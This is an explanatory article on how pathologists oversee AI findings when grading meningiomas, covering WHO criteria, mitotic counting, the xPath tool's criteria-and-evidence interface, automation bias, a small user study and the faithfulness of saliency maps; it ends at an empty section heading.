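# Overseeing AI findings with multiple criteria and on-demand evidence: lessons from tumour grading

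## How tumours are graded and what it means to oversee an AI's findings

Tumour grading means judging from a tissue sample how aggressively a tumour is likely to behave. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, examines the sample under a microscope and gives the tumour a number. A higher number means the tumour is more likely to grow back after treatment. Grade differs from stage, which records how far a cancer has spread. Software can now do part of the grading. It searches images of the tissue for relevant features, counts them and proposes a grade. A *finding* is anything the software reports as true of the case, including a count of dividing cells or the proposed grade. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the findings and is responsible for the decision.

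The best-documented example of such a review concerns meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It is the most common tumour to start there. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts meningiomas into three grades, and most are grade 1. In *Double Staining Immunohistochemistry and Digital Pathology*, a 2026 study of 97 cases, 72 were grade 1, 19 were grade 2 (also called atypical) and six were grade 3.

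The grade guides treatment after surgery. Low-risk patients, whose tumours are grade 1, usually need only monitoring. *Low-Risk Meningioma* (Rogers, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 90% of them had no tumour progression at three and five years. For grade 2, doctors argued for years about whether to add radiotherapy when the surgeon had already removed the whole tumour. *Radiotherapy halves the risk of brain tumour returning after surgery* (Cornmell, 2026) describes the first randomised trial of that question, which assigned 157 such patients to radiotherapy or observation. Over a median of five years, the tumour came back in 14% of the radiotherapy group and 30% of the observation group, with no difference in quality of life. The trial's leaders conclude that doctors should offer these patients radiotherapy. Mistaking one grade for the other can therefore expose a patient to needless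 radiation or delay treatment they need.

### From the operating theatre to the screen

The surgeon sends the tumour to a pathology laboratory, where technicians preserve the tissue in formalin, set it in a block of paraffin wax and shave off very thin sections. *cIMPACT-NOW update 8* (Sahm, Aldape and colleagues, 2024), a set of expert recommendations on grading meningiomas, advises making them three to five thousandths of a millimetre thick. Each section goes onto a glass slide. Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so the laboratory adds dyes. The standard pair, known as H&E, is haematoxylin, which turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner can then photograph the slide at high magnification to make a *whole-slide image*, which the pathologist pans and zooms on a screen like an online map.

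One of the main things pathologists look for on an H&E slide is mitosis, when a cell divides in two. The chromosomes bunch into dark clumps or bars that trained pathologists can recognise. Many mitoses in a small area suggest a fast-growing tumour. *Testing Meningiomas With Methylation Arrays* (2025) reviewed 441 grade 2 meningiomas and found that mitotic activity was the most common reason for the grade, accounting for 247 of them.

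Pathologists count mitoses in *high-power fields*, each the area visible through a microscope at 400-fold magnification. The *mitotic count* is the number of dividing cells in ten adjoining fields, which the pathologist should place in the hotspot, where divisions are densest. The definition assumes a field of 0.16 square millimetres, which on a screen corresponds to a square of tissue 0.4 millimetres a side. Most current microscopes show about 0.23 or 0.24 square millimetres, so ten of their fields cover nearly 50% more tissue. Sahm and colleagues suggest counting about seven of these larger fields. The 2021 WHO classification removes the ambiguity by stating its thresholds per square millimetre.

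A second stain, Ki-67, marks a protein that cells make as they go through the cycle of growth and division. It stains many more cells than the few in visible mitosis, and pathologists report the percentage of tumour cells that take it up. This gives a quick sense of where to look and how active the tumour is. *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says Ki-67 cannot replace the mitotic count, because staining varies between hospitals, estimates of the percentage are subjective and there is no clear cut-off. Genetic tests now settle the grade of a small minority of tumours, but most grade 1 and grade 2 diagnoses still depend on someone looking at tissue.

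### Why grading is slow and pathologists disagree

An operation typically yields eight to twelve H&E slides. For *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2022), Gu, Liang and colleagues watched four experienced pathologists examine a meningioma and then interviewed them. One said that when a tumour shows no obvious sign of malignancy, the pathologist has to search every slide at high power for mitoses, which takes a few hours.

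A piece of tissue measuring two centimetres by one and a half holds nearly 1,900 high-power fields. In the 2024 mitosis study, pathologists took about 24 and a half minutes to mark the mitoses in 48 fields, or half a minute each. At that pace, one slide would take around 16 hours, though empty fields go faster than the crowded ones in the study. Pathologists therefore scan at low magnification and zoom in only where something catches their attention. Most of the area they pass over contains no mitoses. On the two slides that supplied the 48 fields, about 89% of the area had none.

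Pathologists don't examine every part of a slide, so they count mitoses in different places. The guideline specifies ten adjoining fields in the most active area, but not how to find that area or how to arrange the fields. The arrangement alone can change the count. On one slide, Gu and colleagues used a computer to find the chain of ten connected fields with the most mitoses, and it contained 19. The best rectangle of ten fields contained 14, and the best straight rows contained 9 or 11. The exhaustive search would have given two of their 19 slides a higher grade than a conference of experts had. Readers of breast cancer slides also choose different areas. In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (2025), the counting areas that two readers chose agreed 44% of the time, and 60% when an AI helped.

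Even with identical fields in front of them, pathologists disagree about which cells are dividing. Two measures help to describe this. *Precision* is the share of reported items that are real, and *recall* is the share of real items that someone reports:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In the 2024 study, 41 pathologists and trainees marked the mitoses in the same 48 fields, which contained 88 in total. The two best performers each marked 74 cells, 67 of them correctly, for a precision of 67/74, or 0.905, and a recall of 67/88, or 0.761. Average precision was 0.750 and average recall was 0.667, so on average participants were wrong in a quarter of their marks and missed a third of the mitoses.

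Participants mostly made different false marks, and a majority vote among three people raised average precision to 0.897. They more often missed the same mitoses. Of the 88 mitoses, 24 were each missed by at least half of the participants, and even groups of 37 people reached an average recall of only 0.724. These recall figures may understate participants' ability, since they could not refocus the image as they would a microscope, and the experts who set the correct answers had the help of an extra stain.

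Pathologists agree less on some of the other features, partly because the definitions are loose. One pathologist in the xPath interviews complained about the term "large nucleoli" (the nucleolus is a dense spot inside the nucleus), saying that "nobody has defined what that means". A tighter definition may not be enough. In *The histopathological diagnosis of atypical meningioma*, Ammendola, Bariani and colleagues (2020) gave two senior pathologists and two trainees a fixed rule that the nucleoli had to be visible at a stated magnification in at least half of the tumour. Looking at the same 35 whole-slide images, one senior pathologist still found large nucleoli in 26 tumours and the other in 11. The two agreed much more on brain invasion, giving the same answer in 34 of the 35 cases. That is only partly reassuring, because published studies report brain invasion in between 4% and a third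 of meningiomas, a range that Sahm and colleagues attribute partly to differences in interpretation.

The four observers in the study by Ammendola and colleagues agreed on whether a tumour was atypical in 54% of cases on glass and 60% on screen. The two senior observers agreed in 63% and 74%. An older comparison, *Pathology concordance levels for meningioma classification and grading*, found that hospitals and a central expert gave the same grade in 87.2% of 172 cases. The gap probably reflects the choice of tumours. Every case in the smaller Ammendola study was originally diagnosed as atypical, and nearly half qualified only through the looser features. Pathologists agree far more often on a routine mix of cases than on borderline ones, where a second opinion would be most useful.

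### Decision support and the trainee's slide

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact badly, and leaves the decision to the clinician. In pathology, the advice might be a count, an outline around a suspicious area or a proposed grade. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give two reasons why AI is used this way, with the doctor still responsible, and does not issue diagnoses by itself: mistakes can injure patients, and the law has not settled who is liable when a machine makes one.

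Pathologists already oversee their trainees in this way. A senior pathologist may ask a trainee to go through the slides first, mark the regions of interest and look for particular features. The senior then reads the trainee's report, forms a view of the likely diagnosis and checks it against what the trainee has marked, returning to the tissue where something looks doubtful. Gu and colleagues copied this arrangement in xPath, their research tool for grading meningioma, with the AI in the trainee's place. The pathologist sees a suggested grade, the criteria behind it and, on request, the tissue behind each criterion.

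The 2024 mitosis study was prepared in much the same way. Two third-year trainees independently marked mitoses field by field, and a neuropathologist (a specialist in the brain and nervous system) then gave a final verdict on each mark. In the study's results, neuropathologists, including those on specialist fellowships, had an average precision of 0.829 against 0.619 for trainees, but their recall was not detectably better. If that holds generally, a senior who checks a trainee's marks is well placed to reject false ones but has no particular advantage in spotting mitoses the trainee missed.

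A reviewer may well be checking an AI that is usually right about mitoses, and right more often than the reviewer is. On the same 48 fields, the AI model that Gu and colleagues trained reached a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.830, both better than the average participant's, and it finished in about a minute and a half. The model had an advantage, because the team that labelled its training slides also set the correct answers for the test, and its performance on slides from other hospitals is an open question.

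### Following the AI into error

That situation invites *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. Suppose a pathologist counts three mitoses, sees that the AI counted five, and accepts the higher number without looking at the two extra cells. The AI may be right, but the pathologist's only reason to think so is the AI's count.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing something because the AI did not flag it. For example, the AI misses a cluster of dividing cells at the edge of a slide, the reviewer never looks there, and an atypical tumour is reported as grade 1. A *commission error* is accepting a false finding because the AI reported it. A dying cell can look very like a dividing one. If the AI marks it as a mitosis and the reviewer agrees, the count may rise from three to four, which is enough to change the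 grade from 1 to 2.

Rosbach and colleagues measured commission errors among 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases a participant who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice from the AI. Omission errors are harder to study this way because the AI gave an estimate for every image, whereas on a whole slide it could leave out many findings.

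A reviewer has to decide whether to accept an AI's finding without redoing all the work that went into it. Searching every slide from scratch would avoid depending on the AI, but it would bring back the hours of work the software was meant to save, along with the reviewer's own misses. Signing whatever the AI suggests would save those hours but leave its mistakes uncorrected.

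## Splitting a grade into criteria and combining them by rule

A guideline combines several separate features, called *criteria*, into a tumour grade. A reviewer can check a finding on one criterion, such as that the tumour has five mitoses or that a patch of tissue is dead, more easily than a suggested grade of 2, because the grade itself is not visible on the slide. xPath shows the AI's findings on all the criteria together, along with the rule that combines them. Its developers call this *joint analysis*.

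Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *xPath*, took their rule from the WHO guideline. A meningioma is grade 2 if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It has 4 to 19 mitoses in ten consecutive high-power fields.
- It shows at least three of five features: hypercellularity (abnormally crowded cells), prominent nucleoli, sheeting (loss of the usual whorled pattern), necrosis (dead tissue) and small cells (clusters of cells that are nearly all nucleus).
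- It has invaded the brain.
- It belongs to the clear cell or chordoid subtype, two of the forms a meningioma can take under the microscope.

A meningioma is grade 3 if it has 20 or more mitoses in ten high-power fields, if its cells look clearly malignant, or if it belongs to the papillary or rhabdoid subtype. It is grade 1 if it meets neither these criteria nor those for grade 2.

Meeting any one of the conditions is enough for grade 2, and failing the others doesn't offset it. A tumour that has five mitoses but otherwise looks harmless gets the same grade as one that meets all four conditions. One false finding can therefore raise the grade, however many correct findings support a lower one. The five features are a partial exception because the rule requires three of them.

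### What has changed in the rule

The 2021 edition of the guideline changed more than the names of the criteria, which was all that Gu and colleagues, who cite the 2007 edition, expected. For the first time, either of two genetic findings was enough for grade 3, whatever the tissue looks like. One is a mutation in the TERT promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene cells need to keep dividing. The other is the loss of both copies of CDKN2A/B, a pair of genes that restrain division. Papillary and rhabdoid tumours were no longer automatically grade 3. The recommendations by Sahm and colleagues go further.

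| Finding | Rule in xPath | 2021 WHO edition | Sahm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitoses | 4 in ten fields for grade 2, 20 for grade 3 | 2.5 and 12.5 per square millimetre | Same, counted over a full 1.6 square millimetres |
| Papillary or rhabdoid subtype | Grade 3 | Graded on the other criteria | No change |
| Brain invasion and nothing else | Grade 2 | Grade 2 | No grade until genetic tests are back |
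| TERT promoter mutation, or loss of both copies of CDKN2A/B | Not considered | Grade 3 | Grade 3 |
| Loss of material from arm 1p of chromosome 1, with loss of 22q or an NF2 mutation | Not considered | No effect on grade | At least grade 2 |

The mitosis thresholds are the old ones in new units, since 4 mitoses in 1.6 square millimetres make 2.5 per square millimetre.

Parts of the newer rule are still in dispute. *Copy-Number Alterations in Central Nervous System Tumours* notes that the 1p proposal is not an official WHO criterion. According to *Updates on diagnostic and prognostic molecular biomarkers of CNS tumors*, growing evidence suggests that a TERT promoter mutation alone does not make a low-grade-looking tumour behave like a high-grade one. Brain invasion has the weakest support. Yefet, Zadeh and Nassiri (2026), in *Meningioma in the modern era*, say it became a standalone criterion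 in 2016. *Meningiomas classified as grade 2 due to brain invasion alone have better progression-free survival than other atypical meningiomas* traces that change to a study at one hospital, where pathologists could assess invasion in only 76 of 581 patients and found it in 22.

In *Testing Meningiomas With Methylation Arrays*, 142 of 455 grade 1 tumours had lost material from 1p, and 106 of those had also lost 22q. If other hospitals see similar cases, nearly a quarter of the tumours that look like grade 1 would become grade 2 under the 1p proposal.

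A tool with an outdated rule can give the wrong grade even when all its findings are right. For example, a tumour with two mitoses, none of the five features and no copies of CDKN2A/B is grade 1 under xPath's rule but grade 3 under the 2021 edition. A reviewer could check every mitosis on the screen and find no mistake. The outdated rule can also grade too high. It gives grade 3 to a papillary tumour with one mitosis and no other worrying feature, which is grade 1 under the 2021 edition.

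Developers can fix the papillary error by editing one line. The CDKN2A/B error takes more work because the result comes from a genetic test and xPath accepts only slides. The tool would need a field for that result with the values "present", "absent" and "not tested". If it treated "not tested" as "absent", it would keep reporting grade 1 for tumours whose grade is still unknown. The screen should also show which edition of the rule is in use, so reviewers can tell when it is out of date.

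### How xPath computes its eight criteria

xPath leaves the subtypes to the pathologist and computes eight other criteria. Seven of them appear in the WHO rule. The eighth is the Ki-67 index, and no value of it changes the grade.

The software first cuts the whole-slide image into square patches, about an eighth of a millimetre a side for most criteria, and discards the blank ones. To find mitoses, it moves a smaller window across each patch in half-overlapping steps. A neural network estimates the probability that each window contains a mitosis. The software counts windows that score above 0.78 and merges overlapping ones to avoid counting the same cell twice. Similar networks look for necrosis, sheeting and prominent nucleoli, each with its own cut-off. Gu and colleagues set the cut-off for nucleoli high, at 0.9, because they were not satisfied with that network and preferred missing some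 cells to reporting false ones.

Two other networks count nuclei, one in H&E patches to measure crowding and the other on the Ki-67 slide to work out the index.

The team had too little labelled data to train a network for small cells or brain invasion, so they wrote rules by hand. The small-cell rule picks the ten patches with the most nuclei on the slide and recommends those with more than 125. The brain-invasion rule labels a patch as tumour if it has more than 55 nuclei, as brain if it has 10 to 55, and as background if it has fewer than 10. The pathologist then looks at a coloured map for places where tumour seems to push into brain.

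| Criterion | Method | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Mitotic count | Trained network | F1 of 0.755 |
| Necrosis | Trained network | F1 of 0.904 |
| Prominent nucleoli | Trained network | F1 of 0.763 |
| Sheeting | Trained network | F1 of 0.946 |
| Hypercellularity | Network that counts nuclei | Average error of 12.08% |
| Ki-67 index | Network that counts nuclei | Average error of 29.36% |
| Small cells | Hand-written rule | None |
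| Brain invasion | Hand-written rule | None |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mitosis network's score of 0.755 could mean that precision and recall were both 0.755, that precision was perfect and recall was 0.606, or the reverse. The network would count too few mitoses in the second case and too many in the third. A tool should show precision and recall separately so that a reviewer knows which way the count is likely to be off.

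The four F1 scores are also not comparable with each other. Half of the test patches for sheeting showed sheeting, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Only 336 of the 8,223 test windows for mitosis contained one, so the same strategy would have scored 0.08. Mitoses are usually rarer still on a whole slide, which gives the network more chances to raise false alarms for each real mitosis. All the training and test images came from 30 slides at one medical centre, and the team worked with a single neuropathologist to label them, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on slides from elsewhere.

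The small-cell output was never validated. Gu and colleagues had planned to check it during their user study, but the participants could not tell small cells from inflammation without extra stains. Most also found it quicker to look for brain invasion themselves than to use the AI's map.

These models are now outdated. *MitoDetect++* (2025) uses a newer network from the same family as xPath's to find dividing cells, and a *foundation model* to separate normal divisions from abnormal ones. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on a huge collection of mostly unlabelled images and then adapt to particular tasks with far fewer labels. In *FOCUS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one on 27,930 slides of frozen tissue, the kind that surgeons send for a quick opinion during an operation, and used it for 11 diagnostic tasks and 12 predictions of genetic and other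 biomarkers. At outside hospitals, it had an average AUC (roughly the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.915 for diagnosis and 0.902 for the biomarkers. FOCUS does not grade meningiomas, but it shows how far a single model can now replace a set of small ones.

Other recent models estimate from an ordinary H&E slide whether a meningioma has lost chromosome arm 1p. They might one day provide some of the genetic information that a tool like xPath lacks, though Yefet and colleagues still class them as investigational.

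Because xPath keeps the mitosis detector separate from the rule that combines the criteria, developers could replace the detector with a better one without changing the rule, and reviewers would see the same layout with a more accurate count.

### Following a correction through the rule

In xPath, a reviewer can reject a single mitosis or override a whole criterion, and the software then recalculates the grade. A correction is more likely to change the grade when the findings are close to a threshold.

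Suppose the AI reports 19 mitoses and two of the five features, with no brain invasion and no special subtype. The tumour is grade 2 because of its mitoses, and the two features don't affect the grade. The reviewer would have to reject 16 mitoses to lower the tumour to grade 1, but a single extra mitosis would bring the count to 20 and make it grade 3.

Now suppose the AI reports four mitoses and the same two features. The tumour is again grade 2, but if the reviewer rejects one mitosis, the count falls to three and the tumour becomes grade 1, because it meets no other condition for grade 2. If the reviewer then confirms a third feature, the tumour returns to grade 2.

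| Findings | Grade | Smallest change that alters the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 19 mitoses, two features | 2 | One more mitosis |
| 12 mitoses, two features | 2 | Eight more mitoses, or nine fewer |
| 4 mitoses, two features | 2 | One mitosis fewer |
| 4 mitoses, three features | 2 | One mitosis and one feature fewer |
| 3 mitoses, two features | 1 | One more mitosis or one more feature |

A rough calculation shows how much the risk differs between tumours. It assumes that each reported mitosis has a 75% chance of being real, the pathologists' average precision in the 2024 mitosis study, and that errors are independent. If a tumour has four reported mitoses, there is a 68% chance that fewer than four are real. If it has twelve, the chance is about one in 2,500. The calculation leaves out missed mitoses, and in practice errors tend to cluster where tissue is damaged. Even so, ten minutes spent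 checking the tumour with four reported mitoses will probably do far more good than ten minutes on the tumour with twelve.

What the reviewer should check also depends on the count. At a count of 4, the reviewer should closely examine the cells the AI marked. At 19, confirming every mark is not enough, because the AI may have missed a twentieth mitosis.

Rejecting a cell may not change the grade, because the rule uses the highest count anywhere on the tumour, which xPath finds by searching for the block of two by five fields with the most mitoses. If two separate blocks each contain four, rejecting a cell in one leaves the other at four and the tumour at grade 2, so the software has to repeat the search after each correction. Choosing the highest block also favours areas where the AI has raised several false alarms, so the count used for grading is likely to be less reliable than the AI's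 counts are on average.

Sahm and colleagues similarly recommend genetic testing for borderline cases, where a tumour has three mitoses in 1.6 square millimetres or two of the five features. After the rejection in the example, the tumour meets both descriptions. A current version of the tool should then suggest a test rather than only lowering the grade from 2 to 1.

### An explicit rule or a direct prediction

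The alternative is to skip the criteria and train a network to predict the grade from the image. Ganz, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic and explainable grading of meningiomas from histopathology images*, compared the two approaches. An AI first found the part of each tumour with the most mitoses. One model then predicted the grade from the appearance of the tissue there. A second used only the mitotic count, which it turned into a score with an S-shaped curve:

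score = w₂ × S(w₁ × count + b₁) + b₂, where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training sets the numbers w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂, and rounding the score gives the grade. A third model combined the image with the count.

The team trained the models on tumours from 341 patients and tested them on tumours from 43 others. Averaged over five training runs, the image model graded 25 correctly, the count model 32 and the combined model 33. The combined model gave the image very little weight. In this experiment, the count model, which a person could read in full, was about as accurate as the combined model.

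However, the test favoured the mitotic count, because the correct answers were WHO grades and the mitotic count is the only criterion with a firm number in the WHO rule. The image model was also small by today's standards and had few examples to learn from, so a current foundation model might well do better. The experiment did not include the full WHO rule, so it shows only that one good criterion can beat a modest image model.

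Because the count model is simple, anyone can compare its thresholds with the guideline's using a little arithmetic. Ganz and colleagues counted mitoses over 2.5 square millimetres, and their model switches from grade 1 to 2 at about four mitoses and from 2 to 3 at about 15. The guideline's thresholds are 4 and 20 over 1.6 square millimetres. Per square millimetre, the model's thresholds are about 1.6 and 6, well below the guideline's 2.5 and 12.5. Perhaps the doctors who graded the training tumours used ten of the larger fields in modern microscopes and still applied the old numbers. The image model may have learned the same low thresholds, but nobody could tell by looking at it.

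The grades used for training came from hospital records from 2009 to 2011, before the WHO changed its grading rule in 2016 and 2021. Updating a model that predicts the grade directly would require regrading the old tumours, in some cases with new genetic tests, and retraining the model.

Explicit rules differ in how much an error in one criterion affects the grade, as breast cancer grading shows. In the Nottingham system, described in *MiDeSeC* (2025), pathologists score the mitotic count, tubule formation (how far the cells still form small tubes) and nuclear pleomorphism (how much the nuclei vary) from 1 to 3 each, then add the scores. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. A low score on one criterion can offset a high score on another, which the meningioma rule never allows. An error of one point can still change the grade when the total is 5 or 7, so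 a reviewer should check the total first and then the most doubtful score.

The best argument for direct prediction is that the WHO grade is an imperfect guide to a patient's outcome. Yefet and colleagues show scans from two people with grade 2 meningiomas that looked similar under the microscope. One tumour came back within three months of surgery, while the other patient was still stable after eight years. Some image models' predictions add information about recurrence beyond the grade. A tool could show such a prediction separately, beside the rule-based grade. Sahm and colleagues suggest something similar when two kinds of genetic evidence both contradict the microscopic findings. The report keeps grade 1 and adds that molecular data suggest a higher risk of recurrence. The reviewer can then see the disagreement, which a single combined score would hide.

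One weakness of explicit rules is that criteria that look separate may share a source of error. xPath uses the same count of nuclei to assess hypercellularity, small cells and brain invasion. If the network misclassifies a patch of inflammation as crowded tumour, it can steer the reviewer towards two of the five features at once, and a third is enough for grade 2. Suppose each feature has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a tumour that has none of them. The chance of three or more false alarms is 0.9% if the errors are independent, but 2.8% if two of the features always go wrong together.

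A rule can't make up for poor inputs. *Classifying Mitotic Figures in the MIDOG25 Challenge with Deep Ensemble Learning* (2025) added hand-written rules to networks that separate normal from abnormal mitoses. The rules could reduce false alarms, but unreliable cell detection limited their effectiveness.

xPath's display makes these differences hard to see. Each criterion has a similar row with a coloured bar: red for confirmed abnormal, green for confirmed normal, orange for unconfirmed or uncertain and grey for not applicable. The colours record the state of the review and carry no information about how well the AI performed in tests. Necrosis, with an F1 of 0.904, looks as solid as small cells, with no test at all, and each counts as one of the three features needed for grade 2. Asking the reviewer to confirm the small cells is a poor safeguard when the pathologists in the user study could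 not identify them from the slide. The display could put each criterion's test results in its row and mark small cells as untested. The software could also work out the grade with and without the untested criteria, and ask for another stain or a second opinion when the two grades differ.

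## Linking each criterion to evidence on the slide

Before accepting a grade, a reviewer needs to check the AI's findings against the tissue. *Evidence tracing* means following a finding back to the material it is based on. Gu and colleagues built xPath to support this at three levels: the suggested grade with its criteria, a list of sample images for each criterion, and the exact spot on the whole-slide image.

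### From the grade down to a single cell

Suppose xPath finds 12 mitoses in ten high-power fields of a tumour and suggests grade 2. An arrow in the list of criteria points to the mitotic count, which decided the grade. Clicking on the count opens a list of small image patches, each showing a cell that the AI classified as a mitosis. Clicking on a patch moves the viewer to that place on the whole-slide image. In the version of the interface that Gu and colleagues described in 2021, a yellow box marks one high-power field, a blue box inside it marks the patch and a small red box marks the cell. The reviewer can then zoom in and examine the surrounding tissue, which helps because a dark clump surrounded by dead tissue is more likely to be a dying cell than a dividing one.

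A slide can have far more detections than anyone wants to click through, so xPath offers two shortcuts. One goes to the block of two by five fields with the most mitoses, to match the ten adjoining fields in the guideline. The other goes to the single field with the most mitoses. If the left side of a slide has nine mitoses spread over ten fields, for example, and the right side has six in one field and none nearby, the first shortcut goes to the left side and the second to the right. Pathologists had told the team that high-grade meningiomas often have concentrated spots like the one on the right, which a reviewer who saw only the block might miss. Both shortcuts also work on the Ki-67 slide, where they go to the areas with the highest percentage of stained cells.

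Using the same block shape every time removes one source of disagreement between pathologists, although the choice of a rectangle is still somewhat arbitrary.

xPath has a heatmap for every criterion. The mitosis heatmap colours the whole slide by the density of detected mitoses, so the reviewer can see whether the chosen block is the only area dense with mitoses or one of several. Necrosis and other criteria without a count also have an evidence list, which shows the regions where the AI's probabilities are highest.

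The reviewer can approve a sample, decline it or declare it uncertain with one click. The reviewer can also right-click the criterion itself to override the AI's overall answer with "found", "not found" or "uncertain". Uncertain cells need a clear rule. When a reviewer has approved three mitoses and is unsure about a fourth, the tumour is grade 2 if the fourth counts and may be grade 1 if it doesn't. A tool could then show both grades, so that the reviewer knows how the uncertain cell affects the result.

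### What happened when pathologists used xPath

Gu and colleagues tested xPath with 12 pathology professionals from three US medical centres: two attending (fully qualified) pathologists, two fellows and eight residents (doctors still in training). They had two to ten years of experience. Each remote session lasted about 70 minutes. For comparison, participants also used ASAP, a free slide viewer without AI.

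A real case takes a typical resident about an hour, so the team made smaller cases to fit the sessions. Each used two squares of tissue, 7.5 millimetres a side, and most also had matching Ki-67 images. An expert chose squares that contained everything needed for the grade. The team made six test cases, two of each grade. Each participant graded one case with the plain viewer and one to four with xPath.

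| | Plain viewer | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Cases graded | 12 | 20 |
| Correct | 7 (58%) | 17 (85%) |
| Grade too low | 4 | 3 |
| Grade too high | 1 | 0 |
| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |

The gap in accuracy, though it looks large, could be due to chance. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least this big would appear about 12% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.12), well above the usual threshold of 5%. Even this result probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test treats the 32 gradings as independent when they came from 12 people looking at six cases. People who worked quickly also graded more cases with xPath, and one participant supplied four of the 20 xPath gradings.

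The comparison has two other weaknesses. Seven of the 12 participants said they preferred using a microscope to viewing slides on a screen, so the plain viewer was not the best alternative for them. The study also compared whole tools, so even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the list of criteria, the image patches or the AI's detections caused it.

All three errors with xPath occurred because the participants spent most of their effort on the evidence it presented and missed features that the AI had failed to detect. One said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself." Evidence tracing does not prevent these omission errors, because a mitosis that the AI missed has no patch for the reviewer to open. Reviewers can use the evidence list to correct a count that is too high, but they have to look at tissue outside the list to correct one that is too low.

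Some participants looked further when the count was close to a threshold. One accepted the AI's 19 mitoses, found five more and raised the grade to 3. Participants tended to stop looking when the count was far from any threshold, which is sensible under the WHO rule provided that the AI has not missed an area with many more mitoses. Boxes can also affect how people judge the tissue around them. One participant wondered whether accepting a marked area meant also accepting a similar one that the AI had left unmarked.

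The team had expected xPath to save time, but it added 1 minute and 17 seconds per case (p = 0.050). Participants followed their usual routine and then also checked the AI's evidence. The result might be different for full cases. The two squares of tissue together contain only about 700 high-power fields, a small part of what a pathologist would normally search. An AI that searches for mitoses should save more time when there is more tissue to search, though it would also have more places to miss something.

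Nine of the twelve participants "totally" preferred xPath to the plain viewer, and the other three preferred it "much more". They also rated it much higher for reducing their workload, at 5.83 out of 7 against 2.17. The ratings for effort are less trustworthy. Gu and colleagues report an average of 0.91 for xPath and 3.67 for the plain viewer, on a scale from 1 to 7. An average below 1 is impossible on that scale, so either the number is wrong or they used a different scale from the one they describe.

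### Evidence about the tumour and information about the AI

Participants also rated how helpful they found each part of xPath, from 1 to 7.

| Part of xPath | Average rating | Participants who gave 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| List of criteria | 6.50 | 10 of 12 |
| Whole-slide viewer | 6.08 | 10 |
| List of sampled evidence | 6.00 | 10 |
| Approve, decline and uncertain buttons | 6.00 | 10 |
| Heatmap | 5.58 | 7 |
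| Saliency map | 5.17 | 6 |
| Confidence level | 3.92 | 3 |
| Probability | 3.83 | 4 |

The image patches are evidence about the tumour. A pathologist can look at a patch and decide whether the cell is dividing, just as if a trainee had marked it, without knowing anything about neural networks. A probability of 0.93 shows how strongly the network favoured "mitosis", but gives the pathologist nothing to examine. The confidence level adds little, because xPath derives it from the probability.

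The ratings are consistent with this distinction but do not prove it. Participants complained that the probability and confidence level were hard to read on the screen, so larger text might have raised the scores. Opinions of the probability also varied, with three people giving it the lowest possible score and one giving it the highest.

A probability can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. A cell just above the network's cut-off probably deserves a closer look than one at 0.99. This works only if the network is wrong more often at lower probabilities, which developers can test.

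### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image drove the AI's output. xPath makes one for each suspected mitosis with a method called Grad-CAM++. The network turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different pattern, such as dark blobs or sharp edges. Methods in the Grad-CAM family estimate how sensitive the score for "mitosis" is to each grid, use those sensitivities as weights and add the grids together:

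map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the grids and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The software stretches the result over the original image, so the brightest colours should mark the areas that most raised the score.

In some of xPath's samples, the colour was scattered across the whole patch. In others it was concentrated away from the mitosis that a pathologist had marked. Gu and colleagues think this happened because they trained the network with one label per patch, without marking where the mitosis was. Two participants found the maps hard to interpret. Others found them useful, including one who concluded that the AI had mistaken neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, for mitoses in some areas. Knowing about this error could also help with later cases.

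When a map highlights the wrong place, the reviewer can't tell whether the network relied on the wrong thing or the map misrepresents what the network did. Researchers call a map *faithful* if it identifies all the regions that substantially influenced the output and no others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, summarises earlier tests of this property. One group found that some maps are insensitive to the network's parameters, so a map can look convincing even when it reflects little of what the network learned. Another group removed the features that the maps ranked highest and retrained the models. Removing the features should have sharply reduced performance if the rankings were good, but several methods did little better than a random ranking. Others showed that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the map.

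A test that needs less computation leaves the trained model unchanged and removes the highlighted regions step by step while tracking the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The test can also run in reverse, adding the highlighted regions back first, and confidence should then rise quickly. *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) applied both versions to maps of tissue images and measured the area under each confidence curve. A lower area is better for deletion and a higher area is better for insertion. The weakest of the four models scored 0.68 for deletion and 0.41 for insertion, so it depended only to a limited extent on the regions its map highlighted. The other models did better, which suggests that developers need to test maps with the network they plan to use.

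These tests can also mislead, because covering part of an image with a grey square creates a picture unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. The results also depend on the size of the pieces removed and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends combining several tests and checking that maps stay stable across hospitals, scanners and stains.

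Even if a perfectly faithful map showed that the network relied on a particular dark clump, the reviewer would still have to decide whether the clump was a mitosis.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

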